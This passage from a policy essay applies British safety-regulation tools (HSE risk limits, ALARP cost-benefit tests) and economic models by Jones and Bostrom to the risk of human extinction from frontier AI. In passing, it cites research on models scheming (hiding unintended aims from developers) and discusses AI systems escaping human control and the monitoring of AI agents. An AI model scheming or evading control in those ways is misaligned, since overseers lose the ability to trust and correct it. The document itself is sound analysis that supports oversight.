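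*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) makes a similar calculation from a different British rule. The paper examines physicists' assurances that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Kent, also a physicist, at Cambridge, took UK radiation policy on nuclear waste to mean that a yearly risk of more than one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable. Scaled in proportion to a world population of six billion, this policy allows a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 10^15, a limit roughly a thousand times stricter than the Canvey figure.

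Kent then counted future people. If humanity could last another billion years at a population of about ten billion, with each person living a century, extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the highest acceptable yearly risk falls to 1 in 10^22. Kent calls this calculation crude and open to criticism, but it does show how much the limit depends on ethics rather than on safety engineering.

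### Why the two limits disagree

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The individual limit alone would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction a year, 80 million times the chance that the slope −1 line allows.

The gap is clearest in expected deaths, which are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. The individual limit allows each person a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, so the total it allows grows with the number of people exposed. For eight billion people, that total is 800,000 expected deaths a year. The slope −1 line allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from an event of any given size, however many people are exposed, so the total under the individual limit is 80 million times as large. For a plant with 5,000 neighbours, the total is 0.5 expected deaths a year, only 50 times what the line allows.

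The individual limit gives an even stranger result for a smaller disaster. If AI killed a million people at random, each person in the world would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among them. The individual limit would permit an 80% chance of such a disaster every year. Regulators need a societal limit for cases like this.

Engineers confuse the individual and societal limits even for ordinary industrial plants. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) list mistakes they have seen as safety consultants. Some companies wrongly tighten the individual limit as more people are exposed. Others apply the individual limit to accidents for which the societal limit would be more relevant and much stricter. Anyone who quotes the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 as the British limit for human extinction makes the second mistake.

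The reasoning behind the individual limit doesn't apply to extinction either. HSE compares its limits with the risks people already face. In its 1992 figures, a British man of 40 had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year, so an extra 1 in 10,000 made little difference. Humanity's natural risk of extinction is far smaller. Kent puts the chance of extinction from a large asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, and considers it the greatest known natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. An AI risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be at least 10,000 times greater than the asteroid risk.

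### Where a 5% risk would fall

The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of human extinction or disempowerment. Spread evenly over an assumed 50 years, that is about 0.1% a year, or 1 in 1,000. This equals HSE's limit for workers, who are paid for the job that endangers them. It is ten times the limit for the public and 800 million times the slope −1 figure for extinction. Even if only half of the 5% is for extinction, the annual extinction risk is still five times the public limit.

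So a regulator who believed the median estimate would find frontier AI unacceptable under either limit, without considering its benefits. The regulator would have to choose between the limits only if they doubted that estimate. To meet the individual limit, the total risk over 50 years must stay below about 0.5%, and experts disagree about whether it does. Yann LeCun's estimate, for example, is under 0.01%, which is well below the limit.

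The slope −1 line would in practice be a ban on AI, and the experts' disagreement hardly matters under it. The total risk over 50 years would have to be below about 1 in 16 billion, and a figure just under 0.01% is more than a million times higher. Nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit, either. In 1992, HSE wrote that the best anyone could justifiably claim for computer software in a reactor's safety system was about one failure in every 10,000 times it was needed. Designers achieved higher reliability by adding a simpler backup system that did not depend on the software. That software was tiny compared with a frontier AI model, and its engineers knew exactly what it was supposed to do.

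### How firmly the limits bind

HSE describes its criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". It says its societal criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A runaway AI system is even less like a chemical works than a dam is, so the criteria may not be valid for it either.

HSE also allows for exceptional circumstances, and notes that what a society tolerates may differ in peace and war. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly said in an interview that the test would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. According to Kent, the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made up the figure "off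 the top of his head". But Kent infers that Compton did think a risk of about that size was barely acceptable for the sake of the war effort.

In practice, HSE has not treated the societal limit as a reason to close sites. O'Donnell reported that about 50 of some 1,400 British major hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's guidance, since withdrawn, called risks above the line "uncomfortably high" but told inspectors that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Operators were to adopt low-cost measures voluntarily and could leave bigger improvements until old plant needed replacing.

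This record may not justify leniency towards AI developers. The 50 sites already existed, and moving them or the people around them would have been very expensive, whereas society still has a choice about AI models that nobody has built. In 1992 HSE thought that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had such a choice, as with nuclear power, than where it had little, as with floods in London.

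*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) makes a more basic objection. It argues that F-N lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, suppose the only possible accident at one site would kill 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years on average. The site breaks HSE's limit with 0.0125 expected deaths a year. Another site, which could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, passes if its curve is just below the slope −1 line throughout, even though it has about 0.075 expected deaths a year, six times as many.

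Evans and Verlander would rather minimise the average harm from accidents. That avoids the inconsistency, but gives up the upper limit that HSE's unacceptable region provides.

### Adding up models, companies and years

HSE's societal limit applies to the total risk from everything that one company runs on one site. Stanley and colleagues point out that an analyst who studies a single accident scenario must therefore compare its risk with only a share of the limit. A developer that compared the estimated risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism with the whole limit would leave none of the limit for loss of control or any other risk.

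The number of sites also matters. In 1988, HSE suggested that an entire programme of modern reactors should together cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had concluded that such a limit was too hard to apply, because competing utilities might propose reactors one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. It decided to limit the risk from each plant and only bear the total in mind. Its estimates also left out French reactors, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain.

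All these difficulties are worse for frontier AI because competing companies in several countries are developing it and often release new models. If 20 developers each had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in a given year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 500. If assessors judge each model only by the risk it adds to that of the models already available, the total risk can keep rising even though no single release seems to add much.

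A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century and nearly 10% over a thousand years. The survivors of a chemical plant accident can close or improve the plant, but nobody would be left to respond after extinction, so the total risk over the whole period matters more than the risk in any one year. An average can also understate the risk in the most dangerous years. If the whole 5% fell in the five years after AI systems first became able to escape human control, the risk in each of those years would be about 1%, ten times the 50-year average.

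### Too extreme at any probability

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that some probability of extinction is low enough to tolerate. HSE appears to deny this when it remarks, as part of a criticism of pure cost-benefit tests, that some consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

HSE can't have meant that ordinary industrial disasters are unacceptable at any probability, because it licensed reactors while accepting an exceedingly remote chance of an accident the size of Chernobyl. It also writes in the nuclear document that there is no such thing as "nil risk". If any outcome is too extreme to accept at any probability, human extinction is the obvious candidate.

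One argument for an absolute bar is that the tolerability framework depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Duty-holders review their risks, and regulators tighten the rules when something goes wrong. Extinction would end that process. Another argument concerns future generations. Kent asks whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. Anyone who says yes must place great value on future lives, and the acceptable probability then becomes too small to distinguish from zero. A third argument is that, if the limit is 1 in 800 billion and nobody can demonstrate that a risk is below even one in a million, an absolute bar has the same practical effect as the numerical limit, without implying that anyone can measure such a small risk.

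The usual reply is that an absolute bar on risking extinction would forbid almost every option, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. A virology laboratory or an airline that carries a new disease between continents could conceivably cause extinction. So could doing without AI, if a pandemic came that could only be stopped with AI's help.

Kent isn't persuaded by the objection that strict limits are "impossibly Utopian", because regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely, and more research before the collider started could have greatly lowered the physicists' upper bound on the risk. Kent would reconsider a strict policy if nobody could apply it consistently. This argument defends very low limits, but it doesn't defend prohibiting a catastrophic risk however small its probability.

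Kent also concedes that benefits cannot be ignored when the probabilities are this small. A physics experiment might unexpectedly lead to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives. The chance of that is small, but not necessarily small compared with 1 in 10^15.

Some people involved in collider policy discussed a compromise called the asteroid test, under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent finds this unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes, and because we may be able to prevent asteroid impacts anyway. The test does at least permit most human activity, but an AI risk of 5% over 50 years is a million times too high to pass it.

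HSE's remark is easier to defend if it applies only to dangers with a credible cause. HSE doesn't expect duty-holders to deal with hazards that are not reasonably foreseeable, though it lets the severity of an unlikely event affect whether they must consider it. On this reading the collider could be allowed, because physicists had good theoretical grounds for believing that the true risk was zero. Nobody has a comparable argument that humans cannot lose control of advanced AI, so the limit would prohibit frontier AI for as long as loss of control remained credible, even if the chance of extinction fell to one in a trillion. Half a sentence in a document about workplace safety is too little basis for such a broad prohibition, which would need a decision by Parliament.

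## How ALARP weighs the cost of an AI safety measure

Once a risk is out of the unacceptable region, the duty-holder still has to make it ALARP. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says the detailed ALARP guidance is for work that is so unusual it has no established good practice, or that could cause a disaster, as at a nuclear plant. Frontier AI fits both descriptions.

### Good practice first, then everything else

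The ALARP test begins with good practice, meaning precautions that HSE accepts as sufficient for a particular hazard. Whoever set that standard has already weighed the risk against the cost. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgments by comparing precautions with good practice.

If good practice doesn't cover every risk, the company must look for further measures. In its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE reduced this step to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An AI developer's answer to the first might include longer testing before release, better security against theft of the model, closer monitoring of AI agents, and a delay until researchers have solved a known problem. The developer would have to adopt each reasonable measure unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

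The order in which a company considers its options can change which one it chooses. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* recommends starting with the safest practicable design and moving to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. An AI developer might start with access for a few vetted customers, and would have to justify each step towards letting anyone download the model. If it started from an open release and added safeguards until they seemed too expensive, it could easily end up with a riskier plan. If several options are reasonably practicable, HSE expects the company to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if a less safe one is much cheaper.

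### The calculation and its bias towards safety

A duty-holder may refuse a measure only if:

cost > disproportion factor × expected deaths averted × value of preventing a fatality

The expected number of deaths a safety measure averts is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people the accident would kill. A full calculation also includes injuries and illness.

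The value of preventing a fatality is the amount a government assigns to preventing one statistical death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts it at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the human cost and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output. The figure values small reductions in risk, not any particular person's life, and implies that lowering one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth about £2.26.

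The disproportion factor comes from the *Edwards* judgment. Edwards died when part of a mine roadway wall fell on him. The wall had a hidden flaw, and the Coal Board had not supported it with timber. Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, a precaution is compulsory unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts, so a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still required. This is stricter than asking only whether the timber was worth more than it cost, but less strict than requiring every physically possible precaution, which would have meant supporting every wall in every mine.

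No court has said how large the disproportion must be, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from the factors that HSE proposed to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The factor increases with the risk because Lord Justice Tucker had said that cost should carry less weight as risk grows. HSE adds that a larger factor partly makes up for errors in the estimates, which could lead to more deaths when the risk is high.

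Other bodies have simpler rules. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 unless a company already has its own. It also reports that Ireland's energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2 and expects a robust justification for anything below 10.

Companies can easily apply such a loose test in different ways. In 2025, Britain's rail regulator, ORR, found that rail companies were applying the reasonable practicability test inconsistently. A year later, it reported that they were improving, with help from new training and a better cost-benefit tool. AI developers would probably need more help than rail companies to apply the test consistently.

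### A chemical plant and a pipeline

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The plant will run for 25 years, so its lifetime chance of exploding is 1 in 4,000 and the expected number of deaths is 0.005. At 2003 values, preventing the expected deaths is worth £6,684 and preventing the expected injuries £2,599, or £9,283 in total. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company should be willing to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk entirely. At the current value of preventing a death, the deaths alone would justify spending about £113,000.

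So the test lets the company refuse a £1 million safety system that would have prevented a disaster with 20 deaths, because the disaster was very unlikely.

UKOPA works through examples of fictional pipelines, starting from the cost of each measure. Laying 100 metres of protective slabs over a suburban pipeline costs £125,000, or £3,125 a year over 40 years. The slabs prevent 0.000364 expected casualties a year, so each casualty averted costs about £8.6 million. That is 3.4 times UKOPA's value of £2.5 million per casualty, well under the factor of 10, so the operator can't refuse to lay the slabs on grounds of cost.

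Protecting 300 metres of a rural pipeline with slabs costs 10.1 times its benefit, while replacing the pipe with a thicker one costs 24.9 times its benefit. UKOPA rejects the thicker pipe but calls the slabs borderline, and tells the operator to check that the assumptions are cautious before rejecting the slabs. The result also depends on the value assigned to preventing a fatality. UKOPA uses £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure adjusted for inflation. With HSE's current value, the ratio for the slabs is 11.2.

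### Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million

Suppose an AI safety measure lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it averts 8,000 expected deaths. At £2,264,000 per death, averting them is worth £18.1 billion. With a factor of 10, a developer could refuse the measure only if it cost more than £181 billion.

The calculation can also run backwards, from the cost of a measure to the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would make it compulsory.

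| Cost of the measure | Smallest reduction, factor of 1 | Smallest reduction, factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £10 million | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 18 billion |
| £1 billion | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 180 million |
| £100 billion | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |

Nobody can measure reductions this small, but some people would find many of them plausible. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 20,000 a year, half HSE's individual limit for the public, and believe that a year's delay would give researchers time to lower one year's risk by a hundredth of its size. That is a reduction of 1 in 2 million, so with a factor of 10, ALARP would require the delay unless it cost the developer more than about £91 billion. Almost any measure with a credible effect on extinction risk would pass this test.

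The result depends heavily on the expected death toll. If the disaster would kill a million people, lowering its chance by one in a million averts one expected death, and the developer would have to spend up to about £23 million to do so. A long delay could cost more than that, in which case ALARP would not require it.

The spending limit also depends on whose deaths count. A regulator that considered only the roughly 70 million people in Britain would calculate 70 expected deaths in the extinction example, and a spending limit of about £1.6 billion. It would be odd to ignore more than 99% of the victims of a worldwide disaster, even though British safety law was written with British workplaces in mind.

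Removing a 1% chance of extinction would justify spending about £1,800 trillion with a disproportion factor of 10, or roughly 20 years of world output. Sums this large lose their ordinary meaning, because the value of preventing a fatality reflects what small reductions in risk are worth, and nobody could pay them. Under ALARP, however, HSE ignores whether a particular duty-holder can afford a measure. In practice, the test would therefore require the developer to take nearly every effective measure it could, and would give little help in deciding when to stop.

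### Whether delay counts as a cost

The cost side of the formula covers the developer's own expenses and any output it permanently loses. Under HSE's checklist, the developer must subtract any savings from the measure and may not inflate the cost by choosing a deluxe version.

Delayed output counts as a much smaller cost than lost output. If an oil platform stops for safety work, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. The company may therefore count lost interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the full value of the oil.

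Delaying an AI model is like leaving oil in the ground if its sales are postponed rather than lost. If a model would be obsolete within a year, a six-month delay could permanently eliminate half of its income, which the developer could reasonably count as lost output. If rivals had to wait too, customers might buy the model later, and most of the income would only be deferred. A rule that binds the whole industry may therefore cost each company less than taking the same precaution alone.

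The checklist is stricter about costs to other parties, such as members of the public, which it says duty-holders shouldn't count. A developer therefore can't count the harm to patients who wait longer for a treatment. This rule does little harm in the case of a chemical plant, because customers can usually buy the product elsewhere, but the public's lost benefits might be by far the largest cost of delaying frontier AI.

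A developer could try to use HSE's rule on transferred risk to count the risk to patients. Scaffolders who put up screens to protect passers-by from falling objects risk falling themselves. If that risk, once properly controlled, is greater than the risk to the passers-by, HSE says they should not put up the screens. The developer might argue that a delay similarly moves risk from potential victims of AI to the sick. This stretches the rule because the delay doesn't cause anyone's illness, although some patients may die waiting.

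Suppose a year's delay would reduce extinction risk by one in a million but lead to 100,000 deaths because medical advances would come later. If we leave out those deaths, the developer must accept the delay unless its own losses exceed £181 billion. If we count them, the delay averts 8,000 expected deaths but causes 100,000, so it seems to do far more harm than good.

Including the patients also weakens the case for the disproportion factor. In *Edwards*, the factor gave a miner's life extra weight against his employer's money. If a regulator multiplied deaths from AI by 10 but left deaths from disease as they were, one person killed by AI would count as much as ten people who died for lack of a treatment. It's hard to see why either group should count for more. A government that included all the forgone benefits would probably drop the factor, and ALARP would then be an ordinary comparison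 of society's costs and benefits. The result would depend mainly on the size of AI's benefits, which economists have tried to model.

### Does ALARP solve the problem of infinite severity?

Risk assessors multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this seems to fail for an AI system with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity would appear to be infinite. They say ALARP "ameliorated" such problems, because a duty-holder might deploy the system anyway if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

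If a catastrophe's severity is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to that benefit. ALARP would then require every measure that reduced the probability at all. It would also provide no way to rank these measures, since each would be infinitely valuable.

Giving extinction a finite value, such as eight billion times £2,264,000, removes the infinity. Any cost-benefit analysis could use that value without ALARP, and ALARP's disproportion factor then makes the result ten times more demanding.

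Feakins and colleagues could defend their claim by pointing out that ALARP applies to particular measures, so it can permit a terrible residual risk when nobody can think of anything else to do. The developer could decline to deploy the system, but HSE rarely treats abandoning an activity as a measure an operator must consider. A developer that had done everything else could therefore satisfy ALARP without putting a number on extinction.

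This is probably the best case for the claim, but it assumes somebody has already decided that the activity may go ahead. ALARP can permit a risk only once it is out of the unacceptable region, and according to HSE's checklist, a cost-benefit analysis "cannot justify risks that are intolerable". A regulator who accepted the AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment would never reach the ALARP calculation. One who thought the chance was tiny could reach it, but only after using the upper limit to settle the hardest part of the problem, which is whether the activity may go ahead at all.

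### How well the test fits frontier AI

The ALARP test begins with settled good practice, and frontier AI has little of it. Feakins and colleagues contrast frontier AI with industries where companies can derive their safety requirements from established standards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger particular safeguards. A developer can use such a threshold to decide when to add the safeguards it has already chosen. Under ALARP, it would also have to explain why it hadn't chosen better ones.

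Where standards are missing, HSE tells its inspectors to combine whatever good practice exists with general design principles, such as eliminating a hazard in preference to controlling it. It also expects a new installation to be no riskier than the best existing one with a comparable function. Where some companies do better than others, inspectors can ask the rest whether the higher standard has become good practice. For example, if one developer monitored all its internal AI agents, its competitors would have to explain why they didn't. This could raise standards quickly, though it wouldn't help if the best developer's precautions were also inadequate.

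A harder problem is that nobody knows how much most AI safety measures reduce the risk of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. A training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but the ALARP formula requires the resulting change in the probability of mass death, and nobody knows how to calculate that from the drop in scheming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes generally involve debatable assumptions.

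Uncertainty about a measure's benefit counts against the duty-holder. UKOPA advises operators to follow the precautionary principle if they can't assess the benefit well enough to tell whether the measure is reasonably practicable. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a company whose ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that has not made a compelling case against the measure unless it used the most cautious value. If estimates of an AI measure's risk reduction ranged from one in a billion to one in a million, the developer would have to use the upper end, which is a thousand times more demanding than the lower end.

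The drawback is that anyone with a plausible story could make a useless measure compulsory. It helps a little to work out how much a measure must reduce risk to justify its cost. A £10 million test needs to reduce extinction risk by only 1 in 18 billion, and assessors can ask whether it could credibly do so. When measures compete for the same staff or computers, the developer still needs some idea of which works better, even if it can't estimate the total risk.

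Critics of AI companies often complain that the companies pay for safety while everyone bears the risk. ALARP suits this situation well because it requires a company to count the harm to everyone it endangers, and doesn't let it skip a measure because it can't afford it. The weakness is in enforcement, because the company does the calculation and knows far more about its systems than the inspector does. Courts can punish a chemical company after an explosion, but no courts would exist after human extinction. The best remedy is to make the developer show that it has reduced risks far enough before it acts. Where the law requires plant designers to submit their safety plans, HSE can reject a plan that doesn't do this and can sometimes stop further work.

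Competition is a more serious difficulty. A careful developer that delays a model may lose its lead to a careless one abroad, so the world could end up no safer. This effect is real, though developers have an obvious interest in exaggerating it, and HSE can impose the same requirements only on the companies it regulates.

The test can account for rivals by using the net reduction in risk. Suppose a delay would reduce a developer's own contribution to extinction risk by ten in a million but increase its rivals' contribution by four in a million. The net reduction is six in a million, worth about £109 billion before applying a disproportion factor. To avoid the delay on this ground, the developer would need to show that its rivals would cancel nearly all of the benefit. That might be true of a long unilateral pause, but it is much less plausible for better security, which would also make it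 harder for rivals to steal the model.

Some of these problems should shrink with time, because ALARP requires periodic review. A measure that is too expensive or poorly understood today may become compulsory next year, and HSE says that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. But the duty to improve is weaker for existing plant, since refitting it often costs more than building a safer new one. The equivalent problem for AI is worse if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer can't add a safeguard to copies already downloaded. It would therefore need to apply the full test before publication.

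### Inspecting welds with AI

In a narrow use of AI, assessors can put real numbers into most of the calculation. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) analysed an image classifier that looks for flaws in X-ray images of welds. The five researchers, three of whom are affiliated with HSE, accepted that such a classifier could work and asked when it would be a better choice than a human inspector.

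They compared three ways of inspecting welds. An inspector could examine every image, at £350 each, or the classifier could make every decision. In a hybrid approach, the inspector would examine only images in which the classifier had found a crack or a lack of penetration (weld metal missing from the joint), the two more serious flaws. The team tested the classifier on 246 images. It passed as sound 2 of the 64 cracked welds, 7 of the 45 porous welds and none of the 60 that lacked penetration.

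The researchers then calculated the average cost per image, including inspections, repairs and the expected losses from failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The classifier looks expensive for welds that lack penetration, even though it made no mistakes on them, because 60 successes don't prove that it is perfect. Under the statistical method, it still has about a 1 in 64 chance of passing the next such weld as sound, and the resulting failure could be very costly.

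If the three kinds of flaw are equally common, the hybrid is the cheapest approach when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. The researchers assumed that human inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic and biases the comparison against the classifier.

Their method is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to the *Edwards* test, because it has no disproportion factor. If the failure losses represented deaths and injuries and were given ten times the weight, the hybrid would be preferable only when roughly 98% of the welds were sound. An operator who followed the published threshold could therefore choose the classifier when too few welds were sound to justify it.

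Adding the factor would be easy because everything else it needs already exists. The welds have four possible states, engineers know the right answers for the test images, and an inspector can take over if the classifier isn't good enough. Many uses of AI in factories and hospitals probably have the same advantages. But for a frontier model that might help someone start a pandemic, nobody has a list of all the outcomes or a set of past cases to test it on.

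One part of the method could still help frontier developers decide whether to pay for a safety test. Di Francesco and colleagues calculated how much an operator should pay for further testing by asking whether the results could change its decision. For 100 images of welds that lacked penetration, where the costs of the three approaches were close, perfect information about the classifier's reliability was worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it was worth nothing, because the operator would choose the hybrid anyway. By the same reasoning, a safety test on a frontier model is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the developer's plans.

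## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

HSE considers the benefits of an activity only once its risk is below the upper limit. Economists usually set no such limit. They measure benefits and risks in the same units and look for the point at which more of the activity stops being worthwhile. Jones, an economist at Stanford, did this for advanced AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Jones imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asked how long society should choose to run it.

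Growth of 10% would be five times the American average of the past 150 years, and Jones chose it as a deliberately generous assumption about AI's benefits. The risk figures are, in Jones's words, "completely made up". The model helps identify the assumptions that matter most, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is.

### When to switch the AI off

To compare growth with deaths, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. American policymakers value a statistical life at about $10 million. If a typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

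Running the AI for one more year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of 6 years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption, and a gain of 10%. The loss and the gain both apply to every later year, so the comparison is the same however far ahead we look. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, so society should never switch the AI on.

The general rule takes a little calculus. If the AI runs for T years, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly extinction risk. Let u(c) be utility, the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c in a year, with death counting as zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

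e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer loses δ × u(c) through extra risk and gains g × c × u′(c) through growth, where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain, which happens when:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The AI should run until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals growth divided by risk, which is 10% / 1% = 10. A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they would pay more to stay alive.

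Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society chooses T, and if it survives, consumption stays at the new level forever.

### How quickly extra money loses its value

How long the AI runs depends mostly on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. In this model, a higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer.

With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is 6 + ln(c). This value reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, which is about 55 times today's consumption. At 10% growth, consumption takes 40 years to reach that level, and the total chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

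With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by only 57% and the total risk is about 4%. Jones's table has the same results, along with those for γ = 3.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at the end | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | 0 |
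| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

Log utility oddly implies that society should accept more total risk as AI gets safer. If engineers halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years, and the total risk would rise to 50%. By then consumption would be more than a million times today's. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk that society should accept approaches 63%, because society would use every improvement in safety to run the AI for longer. This is a good reason not to rely on log utility when gains are this large.

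Most estimates of γ are probably above 1. The blogger harsimony, who reworked the model in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), puts the measured value at around 1.5. With that figure, Jones's rule gives about eight years of AI and a total risk of 8%.

Utility has an upper bound when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 it equals 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and would approach 7 as consumption grew without limit, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better. In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that will either kill everyone or immediately bring infinite consumption. If the economy would otherwise never grow, the largest acceptable risk is one in seven, since a six-in-seven chance of utility 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. But Jones assumes 2% growth without AI, so people would get steadily closer to the maximum anyway, which halves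 the acceptable risk to about 7%.

Log utility has no maximum, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. Bounded utility seems more sensible, but it relies on a formula fitted to present-day incomes, and nobody has observed how people with 50 times an American income trade money against their lives.

The result also depends on the starting value of 6, which reflects American policy. HSE's value of preventing a fatality is £2,264,000, or about £57,000 a year over 40 years, which is perhaps two or three times what an average British person consumes. If the starting value were 3, a society with log utility should run an AI with a 2% yearly risk for 20 years instead of never using it.

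The growth assumption matters just as much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will speed up only once AI can do nearly all the tasks that hold production back, which delays the large gains. These "weak links" may also bring the dangers forward, because an attacker can do great harm by damaging only one of them. If AI produced 5% growth instead of 10%, the expected loss from an extra year of AI would exceed the gain even at a 1% risk, and society should never switch it on.

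### Trading lives for lives

The results are very different if AI also lengthens lives. In the second model, Jones supposes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest one-time extinction risk that would be worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
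| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Longer lives count for so much because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A second car is worth less than the first, but in the model extra years of life don't lose value in this way. The model does discount future years at 1% plus the death rate, so halving the death rate cuts the discount from 2% to 1.5% and makes the same stream of future wellbeing worth a third more. A 75% chance of a future worth a third more has the same expected value as the original future for certain, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%.

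For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent, so the economic case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits.

### Superintelligence as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the medical argument much further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", not to playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it would mean that many people die whom it could have saved.

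Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97.1%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

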